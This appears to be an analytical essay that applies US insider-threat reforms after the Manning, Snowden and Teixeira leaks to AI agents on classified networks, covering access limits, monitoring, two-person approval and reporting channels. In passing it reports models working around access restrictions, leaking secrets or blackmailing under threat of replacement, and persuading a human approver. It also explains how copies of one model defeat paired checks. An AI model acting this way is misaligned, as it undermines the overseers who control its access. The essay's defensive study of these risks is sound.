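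The Department of Defense Inspector General's auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, but some of those were only partly done. The NSA's managers replied that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no agency could eliminate the risk from insiders. The Inspector General agreed with both points but still thought the agency should have had a strategy.

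Limits on access carry over to AI components better than any other measure, because they act on the account regardless of who or what is using it. An agency can also apply them more strictly to software, since it doesn't have to consider seniority or morale. It can let a component open one collection for one task and withdraw that permission an hour later, which would be intolerable for an analyst. The NSA's method of cancelling permissions and making people apply again would cause little disruption if used on agents, because an agent that nobody asks to restore was probably not doing much.

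The NSA's experience suggests that the hard part is keeping the number of privileged users down afterwards. The agency lost count of its privileged users when it had only about 1,000 system administrators with access like Snowden's, a figure its director gave Congress, according to The Washington Times (2013). By comparison, Pentagon staff built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil within a few months.

Strict limits also reduce a component's usefulness more as it becomes more general. A tool that checks invoices can do its job with access only to invoices. But an assistant that answers any question an officer might ask, like Takai and Ferguson's general analyst, gets worse at its job with every collection it can't open. Martin and Mercer add that access controls are never fully secure and that a determined insider can often get around them. Claude repeatedly worked around restrictions in Anthropic's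 incidents, which suggests that some components will try to do the same, so an agency should investigate repeated refused access requests.

### Logging and activity monitoring

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) on classified networks in October 2011, after the WikiLeaks disclosures. The order gave agencies the "twin goals" of sharing classified information and safeguarding it. It required each agency that uses classified networks to run an insider threat programme, and set up a task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to write common standards.

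The task force's standards followed in November 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), a collection that includes later material, reproduces them. The accompanying policy describes monitoring as a search for "anomalous user behavior" that uses automatic triggers on classified networks. Programme staff then compare the results with other records, such as print logs, travel reports and disciplinary files.

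Agencies were slow to do this. After the 2011 Senate hearing, an intelligence official wrote that the FBI and CIA had "robust" programmes and that the NSA was still developing its own, according to written answers published in part by the Federation of American Scientists. Snowden began copying files at the NSA in 2012, and the agency's director later said that no red flags had gone up, according to Rappler. The CIA's programme did not cover the network from which Schulte took its hacking tools in 2016. That year, the Defense Department's auditors found that the NSA had still not fully introduced technology to oversee its privileged users. In guidance drafted in 2018, the task force acknowledged that many agencies were still working towards the minimum standards.

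The known failures mostly involve monitoring that was missing or incomplete, so they show little about how well complete monitoring would work. Complete monitoring would produce many false alarms. SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users in 2011. If an alert wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each day, investigators would have to look into 400 to 500 innocent people daily, and might well dismiss an alert about a real leaker.

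Monitoring of this kind depends on an agency knowing what normal behaviour looks like. The agency can compare a human user with colleagues in the same job or with the user's own past behaviour. The House Intelligence Committee thought an even simpler check would have helped against Snowden: an automatic alert for malicious use of downloading tools such as wget. An alert for automated downloading would be nearly useless on an AI component, because the component is meant to fetch documents automatically.

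Comparing a component with its peers doesn't work well either. If every session runs the same model with the same fault, they all misbehave in the same way and none stands out. An agency therefore has to define normal behaviour from the task, including which collections the component should need, roughly how many documents it should open and where its answers should go. Pistillo and colleagues want a list of disqualifying anomalies but don't propose any.

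Measuring normal behavior is fairly easy for a component with one job, and perhaps easier than for a person. An engineer can run the component on a thousand ordinary cases and record what it opens, and personal troubles won't change its habits. A general assistant is harder to measure because its tasks vary so much. Its normal range also shifts when the developer updates the model or staff find a new use for it, so somebody has to measure it again each time.

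Monitoring carries over to an AI component only after someone has defined the component's normal behaviour. Without that definition, investigators can still use the logs to reconstruct a leak, as they did in the Manning case, but the logs can't trigger a useful alarm while the leak is happening.

### A second person for administrators

Within weeks of Snowden's first disclosures, NSA director Keith Alexander announced a "two-man rule", under which a system administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that the two administrators were to have comparable authority and experience, presumably so that the second would understand what the first was doing and feel able to object.

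The US Navy had already introduced two-man control for encryption keys after John Walker sold some to the Soviet Union, according to Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (2013), which calls the measure effective but expensive. In a comment, Clive Robinson doubted that it would work as well for administrators. When two people move a key, they handle a physical object and follow a set procedure, so either can see if the other departs from it. Administrators often fix faults that have no written procedure, and they can copy data without anything visibly moving.

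Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the two-person rule worked at the NSA, because the agency took so long to apply it. Alexander said about 15,000 sites needed fixing. Three years later, Defense Department auditors rated two-person access to data centres and machine rooms as only partly in place. They found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

A second approver helps because two people are unlikely to want to steal the same secrets. If one administrator in 1,000 would steal them and the agency pairs administrators at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. Real pairs offer less protection, since people who work together become friends and stop checking each other. Several of Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials when he asked.

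Two copies of one model don't offer the same protection as two people. The copies have the same weights, so if a fault leads one to see a disclosure as justified, the other will probably approve it for the same reason. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the model has such a fault, the pair fails about one time in 1,000, no better than a single copy. The second copy can still catch mistakes that vary from run to run, such as a wrong email address, and it may judge differently if it has different instructions. But an agency that counts it as a second person wrongly assumes that its judgment is independent.

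A human approver is independent of the model but slow. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each request can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that took 100,000 actions a day would need about 104 approvers. The rule therefore makes sense for rare and serious actions, such as widening an account's permissions or sending a file to another network. It may work better there than it does between colleagues, because the approver isn't protecting a friend. A persuasive assistant could still win over an approver, as Atlas did with a simulated employee.

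### Discs, drives and printers

Before Manning leaked anything, the US military had banned thumb drives because a malicious program called Agent.btz had got into its networks. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports, and the military partly lifted the ban, according to the Washington Post article quoted in emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*. The restrictions had not covered Manning's disc burner.

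In December 2010, as CBS News reported, an order required all Air Force organisations to stop moving data from SIPRNet onto removable media. By March 2011 the Defense Department had disabled writing to such media on about 88% of its SIPRNet machines. The rest kept the ability to write for operational reasons, under strict controls such as designated kiosks that required two people to operate. Security software also reported every write or attempted write in real time. Takai and Ferguson called the ban the "most expedient remedy", and it was probably the quickest of all these reforms to take effect.

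The department could have acted sooner. According to Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*, it had begun installing the necessary software on computers in the United States in 2008, but told senators that this was harder in Iraq, where Manning was stationed. Ferguson described many of the systems there as "cobbled together". New AI systems may have similar gaps, since early versions often go into use before their controls are ready. For example, the Army's NGC2 prototype did not log what its users did.

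Later leakers used whatever routes remained open. The House committee thought that disabling removable media on workstations that didn't need it, and requiring two people for each transfer, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether. After his leak, the NSA tried to cut the number of staff allowed to make such transfers. It had lost its list of them when the file became corrupted, so it started again in January 2014 by making everyone apply. But the number then grew throughout the following year.

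Leakers could still easily take classified material out on paper. One of Pistillo and colleagues' examples is Harold Martin, an IT contractor who took classified material home, some of it on paper. The 2012 standards give insider threat staff access to print logs, but nobody was monitoring print jobs in the building where Teixeira worked at night. After his arrest, the Pentagon announced plans to detect electronic devices in secure areas, according to VOA (2023). Such detection might catch a phone used to photograph a screen, but Teixeira photographed his printed pages at home.

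All these bans work only if an insider has to carry the secrets out, so they don't stop an AI component that can send email or reach an outside tool. On an isolated network, the component would need people to carry the secrets out for it, and the bans still restrict those people. They could, however, take out a short list of damaging facts on a sheet of paper.

The real-time report of each write is the part worth keeping, and an agency can extend it to the approved transfers that nobody thinks of as removable media.

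### The duty of colleagues to report

The 2012 standards require agencies to train cleared employees to recognise and report signs of an insider threat, within 30 days of hiring them and every year after that. In the Air Force, a report should go to the wing's information protection office, then to a liaison at the major command, and finally to a central office that compares it with monitoring, personnel, police and medical information. Most of what Teixeira's colleagues saw never entered this chain.

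Better training might have helped. The Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force reported on group discussions with 199 members of Teixeira's wing, 80% of whom considered their security training ineffective. The wing gave this training on an annual training day, along with many other mandatory items.

The duty to report assumes that colleagues can see what an insider does and will recognise it as wrong. When the insider is an AI component, they mainly see its answers. A user might still notice an answer containing something they aren't cleared for, or an email the component sent in their name without being asked. The duty therefore still applies in a reduced form, but agencies would have to write a new list of warning signs, because the current ones describe people.

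The reasons for staying silent also change. An analyst who receives a useful fact by mistake may be glad to have it, and reporting the mistake could raise questions about why the analyst asked. Other AI agents are poor substitutes for watchful coworkers, since the agents Priyanshu and colleagues studied tended to copy one another's disclosures.

The Pentagon reviewed its security after Teixeira's arrest and found that oversight had not kept up with the growing number of people with access, according to CBS News' *Pentagon to tighten oversight of handling classified information in wake of leaks*. The review led to 14 directives, DefenseScoop reported, and the new measures included "Top Secret Control Officers". An officer assigned responsibility for certain secrets is more useful against an AI component than a general duty to be alert, because the officer can check what an account can open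 without having to see anyone behave strangely.

### The threat of prosecution

US courts have punished leakers severely. Manning received 35 years but served about seven because President Obama shortened the sentence. Schulte received 40 years and Teixeira 15.

These prison sentences did not deter everyone. Snowden's first disclosures appeared in June 2013, the same month Manning's trial opened, and Teixeira began posting long after Manning's sentence. We can't count the people the threat did stop. The chance of punishment may also matter more than its severity, and none of the leaks that agencies referred to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009 led to an indictment.

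Fear of being caught seems to have influenced how people leaked. Snowden left the country before his material appeared, and Teixeira moved his copying from work to his home. Officials counted on this fear when they introduced monitoring. Takai and Ferguson wrote after the 2011 hearing that simply knowing about the monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief". The standards require every network to display a banner warning users that their activity could lead to criminal or administrative action against them.

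A model has no freedom or career to lose. An agency can retrain it or switch it off, but it is unclear whether that threat would deter a model as the threat of prison deters a person. It might even do harm, since a threat of replacement was one of the two pressures under which models gave away secrets in Anthropic's 2025 experiments. A warning banner in a model's instructions could change its behaviour, because models tend to act better when they interpret a situation as a test. But the banner would then work as an instruction with no penalty behind it, and a planted document could contradict it.

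Punishment still applies to the people who decide what the component can open, connect it to outside tools and choose whether to investigate an alert. Martin and Mercer mention an argument from the 1970s that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. An agency that follows this reasoning will want each component to have a person who answers for it and who could lose a career and a clearance.

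Criminal law fits this role imperfectly. Prosecutors usually have to show that a leaker acted wilfully, although the US Espionage Act also covers some losses through gross negligence. An administrator who mistakenly gave a component too much access would more likely face discipline than a trial. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes could also encourage people to hide incidents, as fear of an overreaction did in Teixeira's unit. A contractor whose agent has sent out a password may hide it for the same reason.

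### Lawful channels for complaint

The 2011 order forbids insider threat programmes to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws allow. For example, a contractor who believes an agency is breaking the law can go to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress.

An official channel for complaints works only if the insider wants the agency to correct something and believes that it might. Snowden said he had raised his concerns with NSA officials and would have faced retribution for going further. The House committee found no evidence that he had complained about surveillance to any oversight official, and it held that the law would have protected him. The committee is part of the system it was defending, but its account of his earlier complaints suggests that he may have expected little from official channels by 2012. In 2006, soon after joining the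 CIA, he told managers about poor morale among his colleagues and felt that they ignored him. He then contacted the agency's inspector general about how a supervisor had treated him. In 2012 he was reprimanded after copying a senior executive into an argument with his supervisor.

The committee says it routinely receives disclosures from intelligence contractors, so some people use the lawful route. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have gone to the press. The lawful route would have made no difference in Teixeira's case, because he was sharing secrets with an online chat group and had no wrongdoing to report.

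The evidence for using an escalation channel with AI is unusually direct, since one nearly eliminated blackmail in Gomez's experiment. The channel is therefore worth adopting, even if it works on models for a different reason than on staff. An agency may not have to spend many years winning a model's confidence, the way it would with employees.

A reporting channel for models also has weaknesses that the human version lacks. Someone who can plant an instruction in a document could make a component file false reports, perhaps thousands, and overwhelm the reviewers. The order protects disclosures by "Government employees or contractors", and a model is neither. If a component sent secret material to an inspector general on its own initiative, the insider threat programme could treat the message as an incident, even where the same message from an analyst would have been lawful. A channel also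 helps only when the model has a concern to raise, and the agents that disclosed customers' details during ordinary office work had no concern to report.

### Tightening and loosening

US agencies tend to tighten access after a leak and loosen it when the limits get in the way of work. They had opened their databases because the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed how little they shared. Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011) reports that Ferguson told the Senate committee in 2011, "We took a risk," and explained that the military had wanted its forces to be able to reach into any database. Senators at the same hearing warned against a return to hoarding information, and a Markle Foundation task force told the committee that WikiLeaks was not a reason to share less. Five years later, in its response to auditors, the NSA listed a shift from "need to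 know" to "need to share" among the changes its systems had to accommodate.

An agency that tightens access after leaks and loosens it after staff complaints may reach a reasonable level of access, since a leak is evidence that access was too wide and complaints are evidence that it is too narrow. The agency has to suffer a leak each time to learn that access was too wide, but a person who leaks to the public at least makes the failure known.

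An agency using an AI component would hear far more often that the component's access was too narrow than that it was too wide. Users notice when an assistant can't answer a question, and many will ask for wider access. But if the assistant shows an analyst a fact from a forbidden file, or sends a password to an obscure website, the breach may go unnoticed.

Tightening access after a leak also achieves less with an AI component than with a person. A component that loses access to a database may still have a complete copy in its search index or long-term memory, whereas a person would remember only some of it, and the agency has to find and delete that copy separately. Many sessions running at once can read an entire archive in an afternoon, so the first leak may include all of it.

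An agency can test an access restriction on an AI assistant without waiting for a leak. It can take 500 questions that its staff have already asked, withdraw one collection from the assistant, and run the questions again. If only three answers get worse, the collection was adding little and the agency can leave it out. If 200 get worse, the agency knows how much the restriction would worsen the assistant's answers before imposing it on anyone. No agency could run this test on its analysts, because they would remember the answers from the first time.
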